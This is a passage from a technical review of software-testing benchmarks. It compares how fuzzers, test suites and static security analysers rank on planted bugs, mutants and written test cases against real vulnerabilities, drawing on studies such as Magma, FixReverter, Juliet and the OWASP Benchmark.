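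That width appears nowhere in the program, so the dictionary of constants that defeats LAVA-M would not help. Three of the seven fuzzers in the study triggered the bug. The fastest was SymCC-AFL, which adds symbolic execution to AFL and can solve for the width. Other bugs also took much longer to trigger than to reach. All seven fuzzers reached one OpenSSL bug within ten seconds, but took up to 20 hours on average to trigger it.

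In ten 24-hour campaigns per fuzzer and program, the fuzzers together reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43. That is 36% of all the bugs, but 80% of the 54 with a known input proving that they could still be triggered. Magma's ground truth is therefore less complete than LAVA-M's, where every bug comes with such an input. The team also stopped the program whenever a check's condition held, which can make the count of triggered bugs higher than it would be in ordinary use, where a fuzzer doesn't have these checks and may miss a bug that causes no crash.

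### FixReverter's three patterns

Zhang and colleagues studied 814 CVEs and their fixes, and based three patterns on 170 of them. In the most common pattern by far, the fix added a check that exits a function or loop early if a value is unsafe. In another, the fix added a condition to an existing check. In the third, it corrected an unsafe value before the program used it. FixReverter searches a program for code that matches any of these patterns and disables it, even if that code never fixed a reported bug. The method closely resembles mutation analysis, which makes small rule-based changes to code, but its rules come from fixes for known vulnerabilities.

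One fix in Binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs, made a loop skip any entry whose pointer was null. FixReverter replaced the null check with a condition that is never true, so the loop passes the null pointer to a function that tries to read from it. Before making such a change, the tool analyses the code to check that the program can reach that point and that the unsafe value can reach a memory access. This analysis ruled out 71% of the candidate sites. The team also discarded 102 bugs that crashed the program on the fuzzers' starting inputs, which left nearly 8,000 bugs in ten programs.

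| Outcome after five fuzzers ran for 24 hours, three times each | Bugs | Share of injected bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | 7,910 | 100% |
| Reached | 1,927 | 24% |
| Triggered | 638 | 8% |
| Crashed the program without help from another bug | 219 | 3% |

The 8% is not a detection rate, because nobody knows how many of the other 7,272 bugs any input could trigger. The code analysis keeps doubtful sites, so some of those bugs may be impossible to trigger. A triggered bug also may not crash the program. Triggering means only that the missing test would have caught the input, and the program may then take a path where the unsafe value does no harm.

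Injecting so many bugs into a program also lets them combine. Zhang and colleagues found another 221 causes of crashes that required two or more injected bugs at once. Some of these combinations probably have no counterpart in ordinary software, since one test program, built on the XML library libxml2, contains 2,569 injected bugs. The three bug patterns come from real repairs but together fit only 21% of the CVEs in the study, so the benchmark can't show how fuzzers compare on the rest.

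### Fuzzers on Magma and LAVA-M

Hazimeh and colleagues also ran their seven fuzzers on LAVA-M, which allows a direct comparison with Magma. They give no correlation between the two rankings, but their significance tests on Magma suggest three rough groups of fuzzers.

| Fuzzer | Bugs found on LAVA-M in ten 24-hour runs | Standing on Magma after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 936 | Middle, but best on one program |
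| Honggfuzz | 825 | Top |
| AFL | 5 | Middle |
| FairFuzz | 5 | Bottom, with clear losses on three programs |
| SymCC-AFL | 4 | Middle |
| MOPT-AFL | 3 | Top |
| AFLFast | 2 | Middle |

These groups separate 14 of the 21 pairs of fuzzers. LAVA-M puts five of the 14 in the same order and two in the opposite order, with AFL++ ahead of both Honggfuzz and MOPT-AFL. For the other seven, the LAVA-M scores differ by three bugs or fewer, too few to rank them. LAVA-M's main failing here is that its scores don't separate most of the fuzzers. Someone relying on it would have dismissed MOPT-AFL, one of the two best fuzzers on Magma, as no better than AFLFast.

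The ability to match magic values, which determines the LAVA-M scores, also helped with at least one Magma bug. Honggfuzz quickly triggered a libpng bug that requires a particular four-letter label in the image file. Hazimeh and colleagues suggest it did so because it replaces the program's string-comparison function with one that reports partial matches.

Magma's ranking of fuzzers has also changed over time. When the team extended the campaigns to seven days, MOPT-AFL overtook Honggfuzz by triggering 11 more bugs after the first day, none of which Honggfuzz found. The leader had changed again five years later, when *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three fuzzers for 24 hours on an updated version with 127 bugs. AFL++ triggered 40, Honggfuzz 28 and LibFuzzer 10. AFL++ had also beaten Honggfuzz on LAVA-M in 2020, but the new result doesn't confirm the old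 one, because the fuzzers, the programs and some of the bugs had changed in the meantime.

AFL++ again came first on FixReverter's bugs, finding 146 that crashed the program on their own, followed by Eclipser (139), AFL (120), LibFuzzer (115) and FairFuzz (108). AFL++ and AFL both finished ahead of FairFuzz, as they did on the original Magma. But AFL++ beat LibFuzzer by only 27% on FixReverter's bugs, compared with a factor of four on the updated Magma.

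### Ranking by code coverage

Testers can also avoid choosing bugs. FuzzBench, Google's service for comparing fuzzers, ranks them mainly by code coverage, which is how much of a program's code they execute. The reasoning is that a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) tested whether the fuzzer with the best coverage also finds the most bugs. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours, 20 times each, and used whatever natural bugs the fuzzers found.

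Coverage and the number of bugs found had an average correlation of 0.91 (Spearman's ρ). But when the researchers ranked the fuzzers on each program by branches covered and then by bugs found, the two rankings agreed only moderately (ρ = 0.50). Even when two fuzzers differed significantly on both measures, the one that covered more branches found fewer bugs on some programs, usually 10 to 20% of them.

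The two figures are compatible because the first measures correlation over time within each fuzzer's campaign. Coverage and bug counts never fall during a campaign, so they tend to rise together. Suppose fuzzer A has covered 100, 200 and 300 branches after one, two and three hours, and found 1, 2 and 3 bugs. Fuzzer B has covered 110, 210 and 310 branches and found 0, 1 and 2 bugs. The correlation within each campaign is perfect, yet at every hour B has covered more branches than A and found fewer bugs. A strong correlation within campaigns is therefore no reason to trust a ranking of fuzzers by coverage.

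### How well real bugs agree with each other

Coverage may not be the only reason the ρ of 0.50 is low. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, suspected that rankings by bugs found are themselves noisy. They used a method that psychologists use to check questionnaires. They split the test programs into two random halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, measured how well the two rankings agreed, and averaged the agreement over up to 10,000 splits. They reused data on nine of the 2022 study's fuzzers for FuzzBench and ran eight fuzzers themselves for Magma.

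| Ranking on one half, compared with ranking on the other half | FuzzBench (ρ) | Magma (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage with coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Bugs with bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Coverage with bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, coverage on one half of the programs predicted how fuzzers ranked by bugs found on the other half much better than bug counts did. On Magma, a benchmark designed for counting bugs, coverage and bug counts predicted that ranking about equally well. When each half was a single program, the bug rankings on the two programs were almost unrelated on FuzzBench (ρ = 0.07) and only slightly more correlated on Magma (ρ = 0.18). Bugs are sparse, and a fuzzer that does very well on one program may do badly on another.

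The standard Spearman–Brown correction estimates the agreement between two full-sized suites as 2r/(1 + r), where r is the agreement between halves. It gives about 0.75 for Magma and 0.54 for FuzzBench. These estimates help show how much agreement to expect from planted bugs. If a second set of real bugs would reproduce FuzzBench's ranking with an agreement of only 0.54, a planted set with an agreement of 0.5 would do nearly as well.

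LAVA-M looks less bad by this standard. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, ρ between the LAVA-M and real-program rankings is 0.49, between the bug-to-bug correlations for halves of FuzzBench and halves of Magma. The comparison is loose because the fuzzers and programs differ, and ρ drops to 0.10 without SAVIOR. Still, a low correlation with real bugs does not by itself show that a benchmark of planted bugs is poor. The stronger evidence against LAVA-M is its reliance on magic values.

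### Program size and starting inputs

Part of the disagreement between test suites is systematic. In *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022) ran AFL, AFL++, LibFuzzer and Entropic (an improved LibFuzzer) on 11 FuzzBench programs, varying the starting inputs from run to run. They ranked the fuzzers by coverage, so their results apply to bug counts only as far as the two measures agree.

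In a trial on one program, changing the source of the starting inputs changed the fuzzers' ranking. With inputs that LibFuzzer had generated in earlier campaigns, the order from best to worst was AFL++, Entropic, AFL, LibFuzzer. With inputs from AFL, it was Entropic, LibFuzzer, AFL++, AFL. Three of the six pairs swapped, so τ = 0. A randomly chosen AFL run had an 85% chance of beating a LibFuzzer run with LibFuzzer's inputs and less than a 1% chance with AFL's. Presumably a fuzzer gains little from inputs it could have produced itself.

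Rankings also changed with program size. From the smallest of the 11 programs to the largest, AFL++ rose by about one place out of four and LibFuzzer fell by about one. LAVA-M's programs are small, so LibFuzzer might rank too high there even if all its bugs were real. Entropic's rank barely depended on any of the properties in the study.

In practice, these effects vary too much between programs for a tester to use them to adjust a ranking for the software a company runs. For example, starting inputs with higher coverage helped AFL++ relative to Entropic on an image library but hurt it on a network library. Wolff and colleagues conclude that a benchmark needs a large and representative set of programs.

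### Bugs that somebody has already found

Bundt and colleagues saw that any collection of known bugs is biased towards the methods that found them, and reinserted bugs share this bias. Hazimeh and colleagues add to it when they use fuzzers to produce missing triggering inputs. They accept that this may bias Magma towards bugs that fuzzers can discover, but consider it harmless because the benchmark is updated with any new triggering input, from any tool. However, this addresses only bugs already in the collection, not those that nobody has reported.

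Böhme and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by not listing bugs in advance. They ran the fuzzers first, then reduced 341,595 bug reports to 235 distinct bugs, partly by hand. A drawback was that the fuzzers found no bugs in seven of the 24 programs. The method also still involved some selection. Because most program versions contain no bugs that a fuzzer can find, the researchers picked versions in which Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which runs several of the fuzzers in the study, had already found an unusually large number. None of these papers measures how much such selection changes the ranking of the tools.

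Toolmakers can also tune a fuzzer to a public benchmark, whatever kind of bug it contains. According to Wolff and colleagues, AFL++ was tested in more than 100 FuzzBench experiments in two years, and critics worried that its developers were fitting it to the platform. Magma is a similar target, since at least 45 research papers had used it by 2025. FixReverter can easily produce new bugs from new programs, but they follow the same patterns as the old ones, as with LAVA.

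### Decay as the code changes

Putting an old bug into new code works only while the surrounding code still allows the bug. By the 2025 update, the patches for 57 of Magma's 138 bugs no longer applied as written because the code had changed. According to Hazimeh and colleagues' retrospective, the team repaired most of these patches and retired 11 bugs.

*In the Magma chamber* (2025) examines this decay in 32 Magma vulnerabilities with public triggering inputs. Reversing the fix alone revived 24 of them in versions from around the time of Magma's release, but only 17 in the latest versions. The researchers revived nine more by also undoing later changes, and gave up on the other six when the work spread over too many files. The effort took more than a year. For one libTIFF bug, reversing the fix failed only because a developer had added two characters to a variable's name. More often, programmers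 had added input checks that also blocked the bug. Some revived bugs were incompatible with each other, and one in the Lua interpreter made most of the program's own tests fail.

A bug that can no longer be triggered lowers every fuzzer's score equally, without changing their ranking. The ranking does become less reliable, because fewer working bugs remain to distinguish the fuzzers. If complicated bugs that span several files are the hardest to put back into current code, the benchmark will also drift towards simple ones.

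### Checks that leak information

If Magma's checks were ordinary "if" statements, each would add a branch to the program, and a fuzzer that seeks out new branches would be steered toward the input that triggers the bug. Hazimeh and colleagues therefore wrote the checks without branches. The program evaluates each condition every time and adds the result, 0 or 1, to a counter in memory. For conditions with several parts, which a compiler might turn into hidden branches, they supplied their own machine instructions. A fuzzer that tracks data through memory could still detect the counter, so they suggest repeating a campaign on a copy of the program without the checks and comparing the results.

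Other designs leave the checks out of the program the fuzzer runs. FixReverter compiles each program twice, gives the fuzzer the version without logging, and replays crashing inputs on the version with it. In *FirmReBugger*, Duong, Chesser and colleagues (2026) do something similar for firmware, the software built into devices. They leave the program unmodified, replay the fuzzer's saved inputs in an emulator, and test there for 313 known bugs. They criticise Magma for building its checks into the program under test, but do not measure whether the checks changed any fuzzer's score. Replay can also miss bugs that the fuzzer triggered, because it tests only the inputs the fuzzer saved. If an input triggers a bug without causing a crash or reaching new code, the fuzzer will probably discard it, and the bug will count as missed.

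## Mutants as stand-ins for real faults in software testing

The longest-running comparisons of artificial and real faults come from ordinary software testing, where studies go back to at least 1996. Researchers in this field usually assess test suites (the collections of tests a project runs on its own code) and make the artificial faults by mutation. A tool makes one small change to a program, such as replacing < with >= or deleting a statement, and each altered copy is a mutant. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants a suite kills. Anyone who relies on this score assumes that a suite with a higher score also catches more of the mistakes programmers really make.

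### The coupling hypothesis

Most mutants are far simpler than real bugs. The argument for using them anyway is the coupling hypothesis, which holds that tests able to detect all the simple faults in a program will also detect nearly all the complex ones. A four-line function shows how this could work:

```
def delivery_fee(total, member):
    if total >= 50 and member:
        return 0
    return 5
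```

Suppose the suite has two tests, one checking that a member who spends 60 pays nothing for delivery and the other that a non-member who spends 20 pays 5. These tests run every line, but they do not kill the mutant that replaces "and" with "or", or the one that replaces 50 with 0. They would also pass if a programmer forgot the threshold and gave every member free delivery. A third test, checking that a member who spends 20 pays 5, kills both mutants and exposes the programmer's mistake.

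However, not every mutant is coupled to the mistake. A tester could also kill the "or" mutant with a non-member who spends 60, and that test would miss the mistake. Only the mutant with a threshold of 0 forces the tester to try a member who spends less than 50. The hypothesis therefore depends on the mutation rules producing at least one such mutant for each real fault.

Some mutants survive every possible test because the change makes no difference to the program's result. For example, a mutant that skips a cache lookup gives the same answer more slowly. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* cites estimates that 10 to 23% of mutants are of this kind. Even a perfect test suite would therefore score below 100%, so mutation scores are better for comparing suites than for estimating the share of real faults a suite finds.

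### Coupling in 357 real faults

In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) tested whether real bugs are coupled to mutants, using 230,000 mutants and 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs. For each bug, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposes the bug. If the bug is coupled to a mutant, adding that test should detect at least one mutant that the rest of the suite missed.

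This happened for 262 of the bugs, or 73%. Code coverage explains part of the result. When the added test ran code that the suite had not run before, it killed more mutants in 94% of cases, and 28 more on average. When it ran no new code, it killed more mutants in 59% of cases, and two more on average.

Of the other 95 bugs, Just and colleagues judged that 32 would need stronger or additional mutation rules, such as one that swaps two arguments of a function. They saw no suitable rule for the remaining 63, about 18% of all the bugs. In 37 of these, the programmer had used a wrong or incomplete algorithm, and in seven the fix was to delete code. Another bug was in a line that tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. A product too large for the program's integers can wrap round to zero even when neither number is zero. The fix checks each number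 separately, and no simple change to that correct version brings the bug back.

This limitation still affects new work. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) uses mutants to assess tests written by language models. It warns that standard mutation rules may produce too many arithmetic and logical slips and too few defects in algorithms and data structures. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that no earlier work had systematically studied how well mutants represent real faults in deep-learning programs.

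In a second experiment, Just and colleagues used 35,141 automatically generated test suites. For 194 bugs, some suites found the bug and others missed it. For 182 of those bugs, the suites that found the bug had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both suites ran. The correlation between mutation score and finding the bug was usually moderate or strong, and in four of the five programs it was significantly stronger than the correlation for code coverage.

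Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) concluded that mutants are similar to real faults, whereas faults planted by hand seem harder to detect than real ones. Faults that people design are therefore not necessarily more realistic than those made by a mechanical rule. But all 38 real faults in the study came from one C program, and a later team that used the same program with a different mutation tool found only a weak correlation.

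### Holding the number of tests fixed

A larger test suite tends to kill more mutants and find more bugs because it contains more tests. This alone can produce a strong correlation between mutation score, the share of mutants killed, and bug detection. Suppose half the suites in a large collection have 10 tests and half have 100. Each test has a 2% chance of exposing a certain bug and a separate 2% chance of killing each of many mutants unrelated to the bug. The small suites kill about 18% of the mutants and find the bug 18% of the time. For the large suites, both figures are about 87%. The correlation is just under 0.7 across the whole collection, but zero among suites of the same size.

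In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues looked for this effect in 231 of the same Java bugs and 68 bugs in C programs. For each bug, they drew 10,000 random suites of varying size from a large pool of tests. Most correlations between a suite's mutation score and whether it found the bug were between 0.35 and 0.75. They then drew 10,000 suites at each of 20 fixed sizes, and the correlations fell to roughly 0.05 to 0.20.

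Likewise, scores on a benchmark of planted flaws and a benchmark of real ones may agree because both follow a third quantity, perhaps most obviously the AI model's general capability. Whether this matters depends on the decision. In the example above, a team choosing between 10 tests and 100 could safely use the mutation score, although counting the tests would work just as well. The score would not help a team choosing between two suites of 100 tests.

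Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, dispute that the drop shows mutants to be weak predictors. (Four of the six authors of the 2014 paper also worked on this reply.) One objection is statistical. A suite either finds a given bug or misses it, and the correlation between such a yes-or-no result and a score cannot reach 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a share p of the suites find the bug, the highest possible correlation is

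r_max = φ(z)/√(p(1 − p)),

where φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at the point z that has a share p of the curve above it. The maximum is 0.80 when half the suites find the bug and 0.58 when 90% do, and it keeps falling as p approaches 1.

When suite size is fixed, the share of suites that find a bug, p, is often close to 0 or 1. For one Java bug, 23 of the 6,068 tests in the pool exposed it. A random suite containing a tenth of the pool has about a 9% chance (0.9²³) of missing all 23, so 91% of such suites find the bug and the correlation cannot exceed 0.56. At the same suite size, the maximum correlation is below 0.1 for 15% of all the bugs. For a bug that only one test exposed, however, fixing the size raised the correlation from 0.39 to between 0.57 and 0.70.

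The other objection is that holding suite size fixed may remove part of the benefit of using mutants. A developer may write extra tests to kill more mutants, and those tests may then find more bugs while also making the suite larger. If the correlation falls when size is held fixed, we therefore can't tell whether mutants helped by prompting extra tests or whether larger suites just tend to kill more mutants and find more bugs.

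The correlations at fixed sizes therefore understate how informative mutants are, but by an unknown amount. Better evidence comes from comparing how often suites of equal size find a bug. Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% of suites by mutation score with all suites of the same size. The high-scoring suites did significantly better on 138 of the 231 Java bugs and 59 of the 68 C bugs, with average gains of 11 and 46 percentage points. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues built suites one test at a time and found that choosing tests to kill mutants beat choosing the same number at random. But choosing tests to cover new code did at least as well until the available tests could cover no more. The best strategy was to choose tests for coverage first and then to kill mutants.

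Both results support using mutants to improve a test suite. They give weaker support for using mutants to rank testing methods, because the location of faults may affect some methods more than others. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) examines methods for ordering tests to find faults sooner. It suggests that mutants may be spread more evenly through a program than real faults, which could change how well each method performs. It also cites a study of four such methods that concluded mutants may not be an effective substitute for real faults.

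### Ranking fuzzers by mutants

*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, by Görz, Mathis and colleagues, uses mutants to evaluate four fuzzers. It argues that benchmarks of known bugs are biased towards past problems and that toolmakers can tune fuzzers to them, whereas mutation rules can put a fault anywhere they apply. Running each fuzzer separately on each of 141,278 mutants of seven programs would take too much computing time. The team therefore ran each fuzzer on the unaltered programs for 48 hours and checked which mutants the resulting inputs killed. They then combined surviving mutants that were unlikely to interfere with each other into groups, and ran each fuzzer for an hour on each group. The experiment took 16 years of processor time.

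AFL++ killed 8.8% of the mutants, Honggfuzz 8.7%, AFL 8.4% and LibFuzzer 7.5%. LibFuzzer came last on all seven programs. The three fuzzers also tested on the updated Magma ranked in the same order there, as did the three also tested on FixReverter's bugs. Three fuzzers can be ordered in only six ways, so neither match is strong evidence by itself. The margins also differ, with AFL++ beating LibFuzzer by 16% on mutants but by a factor of four on Magma.

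Code coverage is probably the third quantity here. Of all the mutants the fuzzers killed, 97.5% were killed by inputs from the first stage, when the fuzzers were only exploring the original programs. In a second run with a sanitizer, the four fuzzers ranked the same by mutants reached as by mutants killed. The team also ran every fuzzer for 24 hours on each of 690 mutants that had survived exploration, and only three were killed. Ranking fuzzers by mutants is thus close to ranking them by coverage, which agreed only moderately with the number of real bugs found in the experiments by Böhme and colleagues.

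The scores are low because these fuzzers detect little besides crashes and hangs, whereas a test suite can check whether an answer is correct. When Görz and colleagues inspected 100 surviving mutants by hand, they judged that 84 changed the program's behaviour in ways unlikely to cause a crash, 11 were equivalent to the original program, and only five could crash it.

### Mutants that resemble vulnerabilities

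Görz and colleagues also examined the patches for 100 recent CVEs in C and C++ programs. For 71 of the patches, one of the team's mutation rules could bring the vulnerability back. One patch, for example, had added a check that a size was at least 4, and changing the 4 to 0 undid the fix. In other cases, the mutation restored the vulnerability but also broke normal functions, which would make the mutant easier to notice than the original bug.

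In *Vulnerability Mimicking Mutants* (Garg, Degiovanni and colleagues, 2023), only 3.9% of the mutants mimicked a real vulnerability, though they covered 25 of the 45 vulnerabilities in the study. The mutants were made from patched Java programs using CodeBERT, a language model trained on code. The tool hides one piece of an expression, and the model fills the gap with its five most likely predictions, which should look like code a programmer would write. A mutant counted as mimicking a vulnerability if it failed exactly the same tests. This standard is fairly loose, because many of the vulnerabilities fail only one test.

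Ordinary faults show a similar imbalance. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* reports that 9.92% of 32,002 mutants were strongly coupled to any of 144 real faults, yet about half the faults had such a mutant. Papadakis and colleagues found that half of their bugs had at least one mutant that behaved very much like the bug, but only about 1% of all mutants behaved even moderately like one. A score that counts every mutant equally therefore mostly measures performance on changes unrelated to the known faults. Garg and colleagues trained a classifier to select mutants that mimic vulnerabilities. About 80% of its selections were correct, but it missed half of the mutants it should have selected.

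In *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, Garg, Khan and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, to patch 15 real vulnerabilities and 41 CodeBERT mutants that reproduced them. The models patched the real vulnerabilities more often. This gap in success rates is the opposite of the one for fuzzers on LAVA's bugs. Memorization may explain some of it, since the real vulnerabilities and their fixes were public.

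The mix of cases may also explain some of the difference. Four of the 15 vulnerabilities account for 28 of the 41 mutants. A model that failed to patch those four and their mutants but patched everything else would score 73% on the real vulnerabilities (11 of 15) and 32% on the artificial ones (13 of 41), even though it had the same result on each vulnerability as on its mutants. Averaging the results for each vulnerability's mutants first, so that all 15 vulnerabilities carry equal weight, would remove this distortion.

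## Source-code scanners on written test cases and on published vulnerabilities

Tests of static analysers more often use small programs written from scratch to contain a flaw than existing programs altered by mutation tools, and organisations rely on the results when they choose a tool. *On the combination of static analysis for software security assessment* (Nguyen-Duc, Do and colleagues, 2021) describes one such choice in Vietnam, where a team was building a repository of open-source software for about 2.8 million government officers. Every submission had to pass a security check. To design the check, the team compared seven analysers on the Juliet test suite, a collection of programs written to contain known flaws.

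### Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark

The US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software wrote the Juliet test suite, which NIST distributes. Each case is a page or two of C, C++ or Java with one flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of weakness. The flaw is in a function with "bad" in its name, and one or more functions with "good" in their names do similar work without the flaw. These names let a script score an analyser. *An Extensive Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools* (Esposito, Falaschi and Falessi, 2024) counts 176,451 test methods in the Java version, covering 112 types of weakness.

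One short case concerns error messages that reveal a program's internal details. In simplified form, with a typical correction, it looks like this:

```
void bad() {
    try { throw new UnsupportedOperationException(); }
    catch (UnsupportedOperationException e) {
        e.printStackTrace();               // the flaw
    }
}

void good() {
    try { throw new UnsupportedOperationException(); }
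    catch (UnsupportedOperationException e) {
        print("Operation not supported");
    }
}
```

An analyser can get both functions right by searching for the word printStackTrace. In a real program, the same call may be harmless because only the developers see its output, and the search would raise a false alarm. It would also miss a leak that takes a different form, such as a web page that displays the text of a database error. This is template matching, in which a rule fits the form the flaw takes in the test and may not detect other forms.

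The choice of flaws also favours existing tools. *On the capability of static code analysis to detect security vulnerabilities* (Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi, 2015) reports that Juliet's creators included common weaknesses, easily exploited ones, and ones that existing tools catch. Even so, the eight analysers that Esposito and colleagues tested failed to identify most of the 112 types.

The other widely used collection, the OWASP Benchmark, comes from a software security non-profit. Its 2,740 Java cases cover 11 types of weakness. Of these cases, 1,415 contain an exploitable flaw and 1,325 only appear to. One type of weakness is path traversal, in which an attacker uses "../" in a file name to reach files outside the intended folder. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, compare a path traversal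 case from the benchmark with a real vulnerability of the same type.

In the written test case, a single method reads a cookie, adds its value to a folder name and opens the resulting file. In the real vulnerability, CVE-2018-9159, one method cleans up a path and stores it in an object, and another later reads the path and opens the file. To find this flaw, an analyser has to connect the two methods and recognise that the cleaning is inadequate.

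The second task is hard because cleaning a path can itself produce the attack. For example, if a program deletes "../" from "..././", "../" remains. A default rule in CodeQL, one of the analysers in the study, treats a path as safe after any kind of check. CodeQL and another analyser, SpotBugs, found only 16.7% of the path-traversal CVEs, although both have rules for that type.

Simple test cases can still reveal definite weaknesses in an analyser. Zitser, Lippmann and Leek (2004), in *Testing Static Analysis Tools*, criticised an earlier set of examples because none had complex control structures or flaws that spanned several functions, as real server software does. But those examples did show that one analyser could not distinguish a safe string copy from an unsafe one even in the simplest form. Passing such a case shows only that an analyser can handle the simplest form.

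Sonar, which makes the analyser SonarQube, says in *Enhancing SAST Detection* that it decided to use benchmarks to track its progress. The risk of tuning a tool to its test therefore applies to analysers as well as fuzzers.

### Seven Java scanners in two orders

Li and colleagues ran seven free scanners on the OWASP Benchmark and on 165 open-source Java programs. Each program had one CVE, and the team kept its vulnerable and patched versions. The main count below includes a CVE if the scanner flagged the vulnerable method and named the right type of weakness. The last column subtracts CVEs that the scanner still reported after the fix.

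| Scanner | F1 on the OWASP Benchmark | CVEs found, of 165 | Found, and not reported after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 84.4% | 1 | 0 |
| SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs | 82.8% | 17 | 1 |
| Semgrep | 79.8% | 9 | 5 |
| CodeQL | 49.0% | 11 | 6 |
| Horusec | 29.7% | 21 | 15 |
| SonarQube | 27.0% | 9 | 4 |
| Insider | 13.9% | 4 | 0 |

The gap in detection rates between written test cases and published vulnerabilities is large. Horusec found the most CVEs, but only 12.7% of them, and all seven scanners together found 48, or 29%.

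Li and colleagues do not calculate a rank correlation, but their figures are enough to calculate one. Of the 21 pairs of scanners, ten are in the same order on the OWASP Benchmark and the main CVE count, ten are in the opposite order and one is tied, so τ = 0. Six of the ten reversals involve Contrast, which came first on the written cases and last on the CVEs. Without Contrast, τ is 0.4, close to the 0.33 for six fuzzers on LAVA-M and real programs.

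This result doesn't depend on the strict counting rule. τ stays within 0.05 of zero when a scanner gets credit for flagging the right file, whether or not the scanner must also name the right class of weakness. However, individual scanners' ranks change a great deal with the rule. Semgrep finds the most CVEs (60) under the loosest rule and ties for fourth place under the strictest.

Unlike a count of CVEs, F1 takes false alarms into account. The last column is a closer match for F1 because it measures how well a scanner tells flawed code from corrected code. On that measure the agreement is slightly negative, with τ = (8 − 12)/21 = −0.19. SpotBugs does particularly badly because it gave the same warning about the patched version for 16 of its 17 CVEs. Its rules apparently responded to something the vulnerable and corrected methods had in common.

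Differences in coverage help explain Horusec's rise from fifth place to first. On the OWASP Benchmark, it found no path-traversal flaws and scored zero for the class of weaknesses they belong to. Most of the CVEs it found were in that same class, but they were often XML external entity flaws, in which an XML file makes a program open other files. The OWASP Benchmark has no cases of that type. Li and colleagues did not count another 49 CVEs that Horusec detected by recognising outdated third-party libraries.

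Coverage explains less of the gap in detection rates. The OWASP Benchmark has 11 types of weakness and the CVE set has 37, but the scanners had rules for most of the vulnerabilities they missed. No scanner found 117 of the CVEs, and Li and colleagues attribute 90 to 97 of those misses to rules that were too simple.

One library, jackson-databind, supplied 38 of the 165 CVEs in the real set, and no scanner found any of them. Without that library, the combined detection rate would rise from 29% to 38%, and the scanners' ranking would stay the same. The size of the gap between detection rates on written test cases and on real vulnerabilities therefore depends partly on which real programs the researchers collected.

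### One set of Juliet results, three rankings

Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi compared three commercial tools, which they call A, B and C. They tested only the types of weakness that all three tools claimed to cover, which left 21,265 test cases in C and C++ and 7,516 in Java. They also ran the tools on three real programs with 44 known vulnerabilities, 32 of them in Tomcat, a large Java web server.

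| Tool | Juliet Java recall, all cases together | Mean over the 19 types | Median over the 19 types | Tomcat vulnerabilities found, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 49% | 50% | 7 |
| B | 26% | 35% | 18% | 3 |
| C | 3% | 36% | 17% | 5 |

Whether Juliet predicted the order on Tomcat depends on how one averages its results. Calculated from these figures, τ is −0.33 for all cases together, 1 for the mean and 0.33 for the median. Three tools are very weak evidence about ranking in general, and the gaps on Tomcat are only two vulnerabilities each. But the example does show that one run on a synthetic suite can produce several rankings.

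The cause is the mix of flaw types. Integer overflows and unchecked array positions make up 64% of the Java cases, and for each type, only one tool detected any cases. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on whether a tool had a working rule for either type. Tomcat's known vulnerabilities were mostly path traversal, information exposure and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. The Java cases in the experiment included no path traversal.

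Averaging over vulnerability types can reverse the gap between a tool's detection rates on test cases and on real programs. Tool C found 3% of the Juliet Java cases, but its mean over the types in Juliet was 36%. It found 16% of the vulnerabilities in Tomcat. In C code, the gap was large however it was measured. The best tool found 59% of the C and C++ cases, whereas no tool found more than one of the 12 known vulnerabilities in the two real C programs. The two tools that found one still gave the same warning after the programmers had fixed it.

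NIST's public trials of static analysers, the Static Analysis Tool Expositions (SATE), have also used both kinds of material. Goseva-Popstojanova and Perhinschi describe the fourth, in which NIST evaluated five tools on Juliet and on four open-source applications with known vulnerabilities. Juliet's C and C++ cases were grouped into ten categories, and each tool found no flaws in several of them. An NSA study presented at the same event tested nine tools for C and C++ and reported that 21% of the flaws were missed by all nine. SATE VI, the later trial with injected bugs, removed one difference between the two sets by placing both kinds of bug in the same programs.

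### What counts as finding a vulnerability in C

Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, tested five free analysers and one commercial one on 192 real vulnerabilities in 27 programs. They took 111 from Magma, the collection of old bugs put back into current code, and the rest from older releases of FFmpeg and Binutils. They saw no difference in the analysers' performance that they could trace to the reinserted bugs, which suggests that reinserting a real bug does not make it noticeably easier or harder for a static analyser to find.

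Because a vulnerability can involve several functions, the researchers counted detections in four ways. The commercial analyser did best under each rule.

| What the analyser had to report | At least one affected function | Every affected function |
|---|---|---|
| Any warning | 53% | 36% |
| A warning of the right class | 30% | 20% |

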